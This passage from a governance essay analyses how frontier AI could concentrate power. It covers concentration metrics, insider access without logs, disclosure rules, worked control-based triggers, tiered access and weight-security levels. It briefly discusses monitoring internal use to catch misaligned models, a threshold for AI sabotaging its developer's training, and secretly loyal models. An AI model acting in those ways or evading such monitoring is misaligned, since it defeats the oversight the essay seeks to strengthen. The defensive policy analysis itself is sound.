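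Independence also depends on what the access is for. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They might notice and report an abuse, but they presumably couldn't use the models to help a court or an opposition party defend itself. A count of holders should therefore not treat them like a rival developer.

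Size matters as well. Three holders with very unequal resources are less of a check on one another than three equal ones. A standard way to allow for this is the effective number of holders, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Suppose three independent companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of the computing power that runs the best models. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and 1 divided by 0.38 is about 2.6. The computing power is about as concentrated as if 2.6 companies held equal shares. Squaring gives larger holders more weight, and the formula returns 3 when three holders have equal shares. Competition regulators use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration, and political scientists use its inverse to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

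The effective number can still make power look less concentrated than it is. If one company has 60% and forty others have 1% each, the squared shares add up to 0.364 and the effective number is about 2.7. By this measure, power is slightly less concentrated than in the first example, even though one company has sixty times as much as its nearest rival. A regulator would also need to look at the largest share and the gap to the next one.

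The effective number also depends on whether the shares measure computing power or useful work. Suppose the company with 50% of the computing power also has a better model that gets three times as much useful work from each chip as the others' models do. Its share of the work is then 75%, the others have 15% and 10%, and the effective number is about 1.7, compared with 2.6 when only computing power is counted.

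Finally, the formula assumes the companies are independent. If the companies with 30% and 20% both rent their chips from the company with 50%, the leader might be able to cut off their access, and the effective number in a crisis would be 1. If all three answer to the same government, the effective number could also be 1 for that government's critics. Anyone using the formula has to decide first which companies count as separate, and that depends on which risk they are worried about.

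### Unmonitored use inside a company

The number of insiders who can use a model unmonitored is probably the measure closest to Forethought's worry about executives. It is also unusually hard to interpret, because a lower number can mean more danger. Suppose 400 researchers can use an unfiltered model with no logs. A thief or a spy might exploit such loose security, but an executive with bad intentions would be surrounded by people with the same tools. If the company then tightens its rules until only three executives are exempt, the number falls by more than 99%, but those three now have exclusive access to the unfiltered, unlogged model. The danger falls again if the company removes their exemptions too and someone independent reads the logs.

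The figure is useful only with a list of the names or roles of the people exempted. That list should include anyone with the authority to turn off or delete the logs, even if that person has never done so. It should also state how much computing power each person can direct, because one executive with a million copies of a model may matter more than a hundred engineers with one copy each.

Security staff could compile most of this from account records, but they report to the executives they would be counting. Their list could also miss informal arrangements, such as an executive asking a trusted engineer to run the requests.

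Companies already monitor internal use to catch misaligned models, meaning models that act against the company. In its part on that risk, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated review of how its models behave inside the company and classifiers that block some actions. A log of a model's actions could also help reveal a person who gives it improper orders, but only if the reviewers look for this and the person cannot overrule them.

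### Shares of computing power

Computing power is the easiest of the five measures for outsiders to estimate because data centres are large and chip makers sell to many customers. Concentration starts well before anyone trains a model. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

Further along the chain, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If they held exactly two-thirds, the effective number of holders would be at most 6.75. It would reach that limit only if the three had equal shares of about 22% and the rest were divided among countless tiny owners.

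Who owns chips can be a poor guide to who uses them. Cloud companies rent much of their capacity to others, so a developer may own few chips and still control many. The terms of the lease, which are mostly private, matter for power concentration. They include whether the owner could end the lease at short notice and whether a government could take over the machines.

Chip totals also don't show who inside a company decides how to use the chips. If a developer moves a tenth of its chips to a secret project run by its chief executive, its share of the world total stays the same.

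### The gaps in late 2026

Public rankings were close in November, when Artificial Analysis placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its general index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. In a 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rankings support his claim, though he had some reason to stress how close the race was because he was explaining how much a six-week delay would hurt Anthropic.

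The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Open weights matter for exclusivity because their developer can't take them back. The lag between open and closed models is therefore roughly how far behind everyone else would be if the leading companies ended outside access tomorrow. People who can't afford the chips to run the best open models would be further behind.

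The gap in large data centres was wider than the gap between models. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares single sites, not national totals, but it suggests that a Chinese developer would find it much harder to put that much computing power in one place. However, SpaceX had neither of the two top-ranked models, so the size of a data centre is weak evidence of who is ahead.

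None of these comparisons captures the gap between the leading companies' internal models and their released ones. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. People at the companies and elsewhere were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to train new ones at all.

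The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no scores from which to calculate the gap, but some of the internal models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had described Model 2 as only a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The gap may have widened considerably in the autumn, though a risk report and anonymous interviews are hard to compare.

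The employees mainly feared losing control of the models. Some people thought the top companies should keep the most advanced AI internal and let outsiders benefit through products for fields such as science and business. That might reduce the danger from criminals and careless users, but it would turn a delay of months into a permanent gap between the companies and everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

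Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. According to CyberScoop, he said the existing classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause may well be justified, but it extends the period in which Anthropic's staff have access to models that the public doesn't.

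Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring and controls. This limits what most staff can do, but it could also leave the model with a smaller group in the meantime. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, that postponement alone could erase nearly half its lead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

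Amodei also wants developers to wait before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that the proposed wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic will try 14 days itself. The wait slows the growth of a developer's lead, but it makes the model less exclusive only if outsiders get access in the meantime.

A single announcement can make a system more exclusive by one measure and less exclusive by another. For example, Anthropic's lead over its rivals may have shrunk in the same weeks that its lead over its own customers grew.

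### What companies disclose about internal use

Forethought said in its April 2025 paper that companies had no obligation to make public what their internal models could do. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

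The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, provides for developers to submit these summaries to officials confidentially, so the public doesn't see them. It also requires reports of serious safety incidents to state whether internal use was involved. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on such incidents from January 2027, but the information will be anonymised and combined. Readers might learn that several incidents occurred, but not which company had the most powerful unreleased model.

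The reporting duty also covers assessments of risk, not exclusivity, so companies don't have to report their capability lead, list the people with full access, or say when staff began using a model. A company could comply fully and officials still couldn't fill in most of the table above.

Developers must also publish transparency reports that include their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public disclosures with similar ones under the EU AI Act, which go directly to regulators. Regulators can see trade secrets that a company would not publish, but citizens must then trust the regulators to act, which is harder if they fear a government.

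Anthropic discloses more than the law demands. Its August Risk Report ran to 186 pages and covered unreleased models, how the company reviews a model before using it internally, and how it monitors that use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal, assuming "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can do little but assume the same, because the company decides what goes into a voluntary report. Such a report also goes out of date quickly, and one published in August could not cover the models that alarmed employees in November.

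Outside review is limited by what the reviewers can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR assessed the part of the August report about misaligned models, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but the same terms would have allowed a less scrupulous company to suppress unfavorable findings.

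The evaluators now inside Anthropic should be able to see much more, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews. Amodei says a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. But until rivals grant comparable access, nobody outside can compare two companies' best internal models and measure how far one leads the other.

Some information could stay hidden even from a well-placed evaluator. Anthropic's figures on how it divides its computing power, for example, wouldn't show whether a few executives were using part of the research share for their own purposes. A government might obtain unrestricted use of a model under a classified agreement. An evaluator hired to look for dangerous models may have no mandate to ask which executives can use those models without being logged, and may have no one outside the company to tell if the answer is worrying.

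## Triggers based on control

A control-based trigger is activated by who controls a system and how exclusively they control it. Such a rule would give evaluators a reason to ask which executives use a model without being logged. No major safety framework contains such a trigger aimed at a seizure of power, but company policy, competition law and the handling of nuclear weapons offer precedents.

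### Existing rules that depend on position

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one row depends largely on usage. That row, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" (still titled "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in April 2026), covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as long as they also have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Such a system could sabotage something important, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model. Because the row requires only moderate capability, a company could push a model over the threshold without improving it, by letting it run more of the company's research. Although the row is about untrustworthy AI rather than untrustworthy owners, it shows that a developer can base a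 threshold on how much people rely on a system and what it can access.

An appendix to the same policy contains a trigger closer to what power concentration requires. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, and would delay its work until it had that argument or lost its lead. Anthropic therefore comes close to promising that, if it is clearly ahead, it will adopt the controls on its chief executive that it otherwise only recommends.

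The weak point is that the appendix takes effect only when there is clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the appendix applies. It has probably not applied so far. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, but Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart.

Competition regulators use numbers instead. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, officials add up the squares of the companies' market shares, as in the effective number of holders but using percentages. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, the level of a market with about 5.6 equal companies. If three companies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the total is 3,800, and a merger of the two smaller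 ones would raise it by 1,200. The companies can try to rebut the presumption, but regulators don't have to start by proving that anyone will abuse the merged company's position, which is a feature well worth copying. However, the test only applies to mergers, so a company that reached a 75% share through better research would not trigger it.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also covers companies that grew on their own. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes two size tests. The company must have a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and it must run a service, such as a search engine or an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It must notify the European Commission when it passes both tests, but can argue that it is an exception. A gatekeeper has extra duties towards users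 and rivals, even if nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the figures. But the presumption applies only after a company has passed the user test three years in a row, which is far too slow for a lead in AI that might last ten months.

Two-person rules apply at the moment of use. The US military doesn't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. It requires the presence of a second authorised person who knows the procedure well enough to notice a wrong step. In October 2024 Anthropic planned a similar rule for its model weights, under which access would be temporary and more than one person would have to authorise it.

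Two-person rules usually don't bind the people at the top. A US president, for example, can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the electronic locks on nuclear weapons prevent an unauthorised individual from firing them but don't limit what the military as a whole can do. A trigger for power concentration would have to cover the people whom two-person rules leave out.

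### A worked trigger

The rule below is an illustration. The numbers are invented, and sensible people could set them higher or lower.

| Part of the rule | Illustrative version |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The model is above a deliberately low capability threshold |
| First condition | It is more than six months ahead of every other developer's best model, released or not |
| Second condition | Fewer than five independent bodies can use it at full strength |
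| Within 2 days | The developer informs a ministry, a legislative committee with members from several parties, and a designated judge |
| Within 14 days | Outside monitors begin reading the logs of all internal use, including use by executives |
| Within 60 days | At least five independent bodies get full-strength access and enough computing power to use it |
| End | The lead has stayed below four months for 90 days |

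The trigger requires both a lead and exclusive access because neither is worrying alone. A company that is ten months ahead but sells its best model to everyone at full strength doesn't have exclusive access. A company might also keep a prototype to itself, but if the prototype is ordinary, others can match it.

At the recent pace of progress, six months is about 7 points on Epoch's index, well above the 2 points by which Epoch has revised a single model's score. A six-month gap is also easy to picture. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. If research sped up, the limit would have to be shorter, because each month of lead would matter more.

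Several bodies need to watch for abuse, in case some miss it or keep quiet about it. If each had an independent 30% chance of failing in one of these ways, three bodies would all fail 2.7% of the time and five would all fail 0.24% of the time. In practice a president could put pressure on several at once, so the five should differ in who pays and appoints them. They might be a parliamentary research service, a court-appointed auditor, a university, a news organisation and an allied country's AI safety institute.

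A body doesn't count as independent if the developer can end its access at will. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* puts the number of organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 50. That is ten times the minimum in the table, but probably none of them would count as independent.

The two-day notice has a precedent in American law, which requires a president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it. Patell and Guest describe how exceptions weaken this duty. In "extraordinary circumstances" a president can inform only eight senior members of Congress, or can report later "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning presidents and Congress have disputed. These exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. The worked trigger therefore has no exception for emergencies,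 because a leader who wanted to seize power would have a strong incentive to declare one.

A trigger also needs a rule for what happens if officials disagree about whether its conditions hold. One option is to let the consequences follow unless a public body votes to stop them. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a report in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. For AI, a regulator or a rival developer could make the report, and monitoring would begin unless the legislature voted against it.

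Automatic consequences can do great harm if the alarm is false, as Patell and Guest warn, so the table puts mild, reversible steps first. Reading a company's logs for six weeks because of a false alarm does little harm, and those weeks leave time to check the lead before the developer has to share the model.

### Two invented cases

Alder, an imaginary AI company, has an internal model that scores 172 on Epoch's index. Its closest rival's best internal model scores 160, so Alder is about ten months ahead. Apart from Alder's staff, only one office in the defence ministry can use the model. Both conditions are met, so the trigger fires.

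Two weeks later, the monitors find that the chief executive and two colleagues have exempted themselves from logging and are running thousands of copies. The legislative committee already knows that the model exists, so it can ask what the copies are doing. By the sixtieth day, five outside bodies can use the same model to work out how someone might misuse it and how to stop them. Alder has lost only its exclusive access, and it keeps its weights, its customers and a ten-month lead over its rivals. A capability threshold for hacking would have added nothing, because Alder's models passed the highest level two generations ago.

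In the second case, three companies, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each have an internal model that scores 170. The president signs a classified agreement with each company for unrestricted use of its model. The public gets filtered versions that perform like a model scoring 155. Opposition parties, courts and newspapers therefore use AI that is about 13 months behind the president's.

The trigger doesn't fire, because no developer is ahead of the others by even a day. The rule misses a serious danger here because it measures developers' leads over one another, not a head of state's advantage over the people who might resist.

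Rewording the first condition would fix this particular mistake. The rule could compare the holder's best system with the best one available to people the holder doesn't control. The president would then be 13 months ahead, and the trigger would fire.

The drawback of the reworded rule is that it would be triggered more often. Any company that kept a strong model to itself for more than six months without releasing an equivalent could trigger it, even if four rivals had equally strong models in their own laboratories. If the employees who spoke to Axios in November were right about how powerful the unreleased models are, Anthropic and OpenAI might both meet the threshold already. It's debatable whether that would be a false alarm. The public would have access only to much weaker models, which is tolerable while several companies can watch one another but much less so if one government can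 command them all. The reworded version still seems better, provided the first steps it requires stay undemanding.

### Triggers set off by events

Measuring a lead takes time and requires cooperation from companies that may not want to give it. A contract or merger usually has a date and leaves paperwork, so a rule could take effect when one happens, without relying on test scores.

A military contract with a single AI supplier is the clearest candidate for a trigger based on control. Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with models from several independent developers, mainly to protect against secret loyalties. This could also reduce the risk of hacking. If one developer's AI designs most of an army's systems in a hurry, it may reuse the same software throughout, and a few flaws could then expose most of the army. A rule could suspend a contract until a legislative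 committee had reviewed it if the contract would give one developer's models control of more than, say, a quarter of a force's autonomous systems.

The committee would have to count models rather than contractors, because four arms manufacturers that design their drones with the same model are in effect one supplier. Even a one-quarter share may be too much, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions. Forethought therefore also wants to limit command so that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It wants orders either to pass through several officials or to need approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

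Developers could start with the contracts they sign. Anthropic already has an officer who reviews major contracts for consistency with its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the policy had a rule about exclusive supply, that officer could apply it without having to devise a new test.

A merger of all leading developers into one national or allied project would be a much bigger change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a partnership between companies and a group of governments led by the United States, and acknowledges that it would be "a concentration of power", from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. If the four were equal, the concentration index that merger regulators use would rise from 2,500 to 10,000, 75 times the increase that makes them suspicious. Forethought opposes such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants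 any plan for one to include protections against a coup.

Those protections have to be working before the merger, because afterwards there may be no other developer left to insist on them. Promises about later behaviour are weak because of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A fine or a damaged reputation may deter a leader today, but could look trivial once AI has made that leader far richer and stronger. An outside body is therefore better off with working access on the first day than with a promise of access later.

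A merger may be hard to use as a trigger because it may never have a single date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership in which governments would not ban private companies from training frontier models, but chip makers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Each step might look like ordinary industrial policy, so a list of trigger events should include preferential chip allocation as well as the formal merger.

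A third kind of event, the sudden loss of outside access, has already happened. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off every customer because complying selectively would have been difficult. The order took effect within days, and according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

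Anthropic's American staff presumably kept their access, so two models the company had been offering to outsiders became nearly exclusive in less than a week. No capability threshold could have detected this change. An event trigger could have required the company and the government to explain the cut-off to Congress and allow monitoring while it lasted.

### Whether tiered access would help

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose to regulate who may use a system separately from how capable it may become. Anyone could use Tier 1 systems, which are for learning and have deliberately limited abilities. Tier 2 is for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, and the operator would record their use.

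An independent body would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. It would place the system in the highest tier that any one of these factors warrants. A fairly modest model could therefore end up in Tier 3 because an army uses it, or because it acts for long periods with authority over outside systems. Like Anthropic's sabotage row, the proposal considers a system's position as well as its capability.

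It does little about concentration, however, and the mathematics shows why. Toh and Jain use *X* for the breadth of access to a system, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone, anonymously), and *B* for the most that the regulator allows:

*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

*B* falls as capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*) or the consequences of errors in the system's field (*D*) increase, and rises with demonstrated safety (*S*). It sets a maximum for *X* but no minimum. If only a leader can use a system, *X* is close to zero and the system complies, unless it is so powerful that nobody should have it. *B* reaches zero at the maximum permitted capability, so the strongest lawful systems would have the fewest users. The proposal also concerns who may obtain a capability after a developer has built it, so a chief executive's own use is mostly outside its scope.

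Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access "concentrates capability in fewer hands". They expect a broad Tier 2, and access to Tier 3 for vetted researchers and auditors, to reduce this concentration without eliminating it. The auditors would help more than a broad Tier 2, because Tier 2 systems are below the frontier by definition and the lead would remain. Operators could also revoke anyone's access to Tier 3, so none of its users would count as independent under the worked trigger.

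Adding a floor would make the scheme relevant to power concentration. A regulator could require *F* ≤ *X* ≤ *B*, where the floor *F* rises with the holder's lead. For some systems the floor would be higher than the ceiling, because giving the system to five bodies would be too dangerous but leaving it with one would give that body too much power. No level of access would then be acceptable, so nobody, including the developer, should use the system until someone finds a safe way to share it. This rule is harsh and would sometimes delay valuable defensive work, but it is hard to reject if both dangers are real.

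Who assigns the tiers matters as much as the formula. Companies mostly do it now, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes their trusted-access programmes as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the strongest tools. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give federal agencies access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them. Companies and the administration would choose those partners together, according to Scientific American. The arrangement is voluntary, but it could make the US government the only outside party with access to a model for up to 30 days.

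The threshold that decides which models qualify is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which gives regulators access to models on a published legal basis, and asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse is available to those who are excluded. The independent body Toh and Jain describe, with its published criteria, addresses the first two questions reasonably well. But they don't describe a right of appeal, which an opposition party might need if a national institute under the president's control refused it access.

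### Self-reported data and gaming

A developer that meant to abuse its lead could report a smaller one. To make this harder, regulators could have each developer send its internal scores to one confidential body, which would tell a company only whether it had crossed the threshold. This would also solve Anthropic's problem of not knowing what its rivals have. A company that refused to supply scores would count as being in the lead. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for misleading information about whether it is a gatekeeper, and an AI law could allow similar fines.

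Staff are another safeguard. Anthropic must share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of its policy anonymously, so many people would have a chance to catch a false figure. But in July Anthropic narrowed the group that sees everything, which had included all staff with regular clearance, partly because some of the information was sensitive. The safeguard will weaken further as AI replaces research staff, but chips will still be harder to hide than models. A large gap between the computing power a company uses and the models it reports should be enough to start an inquiry.

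A company might get around the rule without lying. It could choose five friendly organisations as its independent bodies, or give them uselessly slow access. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the five bodies. The company could also divide its abilities among several specialised models, each with a lead of five months. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split up their services to stay under its thresholds, and a similar clause could treat all the models that one group can combine as a single system. Some avoidance is acceptable, because a company that shares its model with five independent outsiders just to avoid monitoring has still given up its exclusive access, which was the rule's aim.

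### Fairness to the leader and the danger of sharing

A developer may lead without misconduct, because its research is better. A rule that makes leaders share their models could reduce the reward for good work or help less careful rivals catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who claims it would must also explain how the influence would become harmful and why the usual means of correcting it would fail.

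This is a good argument against fining leaders or breaking them up, but a much weaker one against reading their logs. The worked trigger lets outsiders, who need not include rivals, use a model through a hosted service without getting its weights or training methods. Anthropic's policy for when it is in the lead already sets a higher standard for a leader, and it could require long delays, which might be a greater burden than sharing access. Some unfairness would remain between countries, because a national law would bind the leader at home but not a foreign competitor just behind it.

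Sharing a model also creates a direct danger, because each additional holder might leak or misuse it. If each holder had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, going from one holder to six would raise the yearly risk from 1% to about 5.9%. That increase may be acceptable for a model that excels at political strategy, but probably not for one that can design pathogens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that neither concentrated nor wide access is "automatically safe".

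The best reply is to set different access rules for different abilities, as Forethought does when it favours sharing strategic advice more widely than military research. For weapons research, the five bodies could see only who was using the model and for what, so that they could detect an abuse without being able to commit it themselves.

The Stimson Center offers another reply, that secrecy gains little time. If open models are six to nine months behind, dangerous abilities will spread soon anyway, and governments would do better to spend their money on repairing computer systems. The Center accepts that restricting Mythos for a while may have been right. Its argument is weaker in the case that matters most here, where one developer's automated research pulls away from everyone else's. Open models will then be more than nine months behind, and secrecy could protect both the public and the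 leader's power for much longer.

### Governments that a company cannot bind

The objection about governments is the hardest to answer. A company's policy can't bind a president, and even the company is only weakly bound by it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives its writer's personal views, notes that Anthropic has always been able to revise its own commitments. Companies that resist a government can also suffer for it. RUSI reports that after Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and Anthropic sued.

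The natural answer is to put the trigger into law. Forethought notes that laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove. Contracts fall in between, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can threaten the supplier and then buy from a competitor with looser terms. That threat is weaker if every developer has the same terms. RUSI similarly argues that a shared standard on access would give companies more political weight to resist pressure that each now faces alone.

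A law requiring disclosure to the legislature and a judge would make it harder for a president to get unlogged use of a model in secret. The law would achieve little if the legislature was afraid or the president's party controlled it. Foreign bodies among the five would be harder to intimidate, but the order of 12 June showed that the US government can cut off foreigners within days. Patell and Guest consider placing American AI chips in a country that could seize them if the United States broke its promises to other states. They think such schemes have very poor political chances at present, and a president would be even less likely to accept one to benefit domestic opponents.

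A control-based trigger is therefore likely to restrain companies much better than it restrains governments. Forethought thinks that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so the trigger could still prevent some seizures by governments. A president determined to have sole use of the best model might get the law repealed, but one who had drifted into sole use through a classified agreement would have to defend it to a committee within two days.

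## How protecting model weights can concentrate power

The trigger in the worked example would require a developer to give five outside bodies full use of its best model within 60 days. Safety frameworks usually require nearly the opposite. As a model becomes more dangerous, the developer must guard its weights more closely, and the simplest way to do that is to give fewer people access to them.

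### Why security rises with capability

Training a leading model costs far more than running it. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for having a model produce about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and can do so without the developer's filters and logs. Nobody can recall the stolen copy. By RAND's count, at least one leading model had already leaked permanently by 2024, and perhaps a second.

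Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how a developer can match security to capability. Anthropic required protection against non-state thieves for a model that could help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction. It required protection against states as well for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and expected to need the same for one that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. The lower requirement for the first kind of model makes sense because a state that already employs weapons scientists would gain little from stealing a model that helps beginners.

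### RAND's five security levels

A developer can't tell from a phrase such as "protection against states" which measures to take. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. It also set out five security levels, each of which includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
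|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a log of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how much data can leave |
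| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; supervision of everyone with access |

SL4 is roughly the level Anthropic recommends to the whole industry for models that cross its automated-research threshold. It should stop most routine operations by states that can carry out more than 100 of them a year. At SL4, the developer bans phones and other devices near the machines that hold the weights, and logs everyone who enters. It uses confidential computing, which protects the weights even while the model is running. It also periodically tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. Four independent layers of security should ensure that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

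RAND warns that SL4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Developers don't publish their security levels. *Security*, an undated talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, estimates that most leading developers are between SL2 and SL3 and that a few may have started on SL4. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of RAND's authors, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

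### How tighter security reduces the number of witnesses

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to roughly the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

Suppose 500 employees have access to a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 39%. With 20 employees, it falls to about 2%. But suppose each employee also has an independent 5% chance of noticing and reporting a chief executive who misuses the model. With 500 employees, somebody will almost certainly report the misuse. The chance that nobody does is 36% with 20 employees and 86% with three.

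A developer can avoid much of this conflict by separating the people who can copy the weights from the people who can use the model. RAND recommends interfaces that let researchers work with a model but make its weights hard to copy. For example, 20 people could look after the weights while 500 kept using the model. However, the developer may still have security reasons to reduce the number of users. One of the 38 methods of theft RAND lists is distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the first one's answers, and anyone who can ask a model enough questions could try it.

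Protecting research know-how creates a similar problem. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Telling each researcher less reduces this risk, but a researcher who sees only one part of a project is also less likely to notice if the project as a whole is giving the chief executive a secretly loyal model.

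Some SL4 measures prevent theft without reducing the number of users, but they do little about misuse. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would take 200 days, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. But the limit wouldn't stop an executive from getting a plan for capturing a ministry, because the plan would need only a few thousand words and 10 gigabytes can hold more than a billion.

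### Forethought's access matrix

Forethought uses a matrix to show how the risks of a coup and of proliferation depend on who can use a dangerous capability. Proliferation here means that terrorists or foreign adversaries get the capability too. The table below applies the same reasoning to a model that is very good at designing weapons.

| Who has access | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
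|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, unless somebody gets around the guardrails and becomes the only user | Low while security holds |
| One actor | Very high | Low if that actor has good security |
| Several trusted actors | Much lower, because they can watch and resist one another | Somewhat higher, because each of them might leak |
| Everyone | Low, because nobody has exclusive access | Very high |

Forethought advises most strongly against access for only one actor, because of the risk of a coup. A security team that considered only proliferation would rate that arrangement almost as safe as access for no one, and safer than access for several actors.

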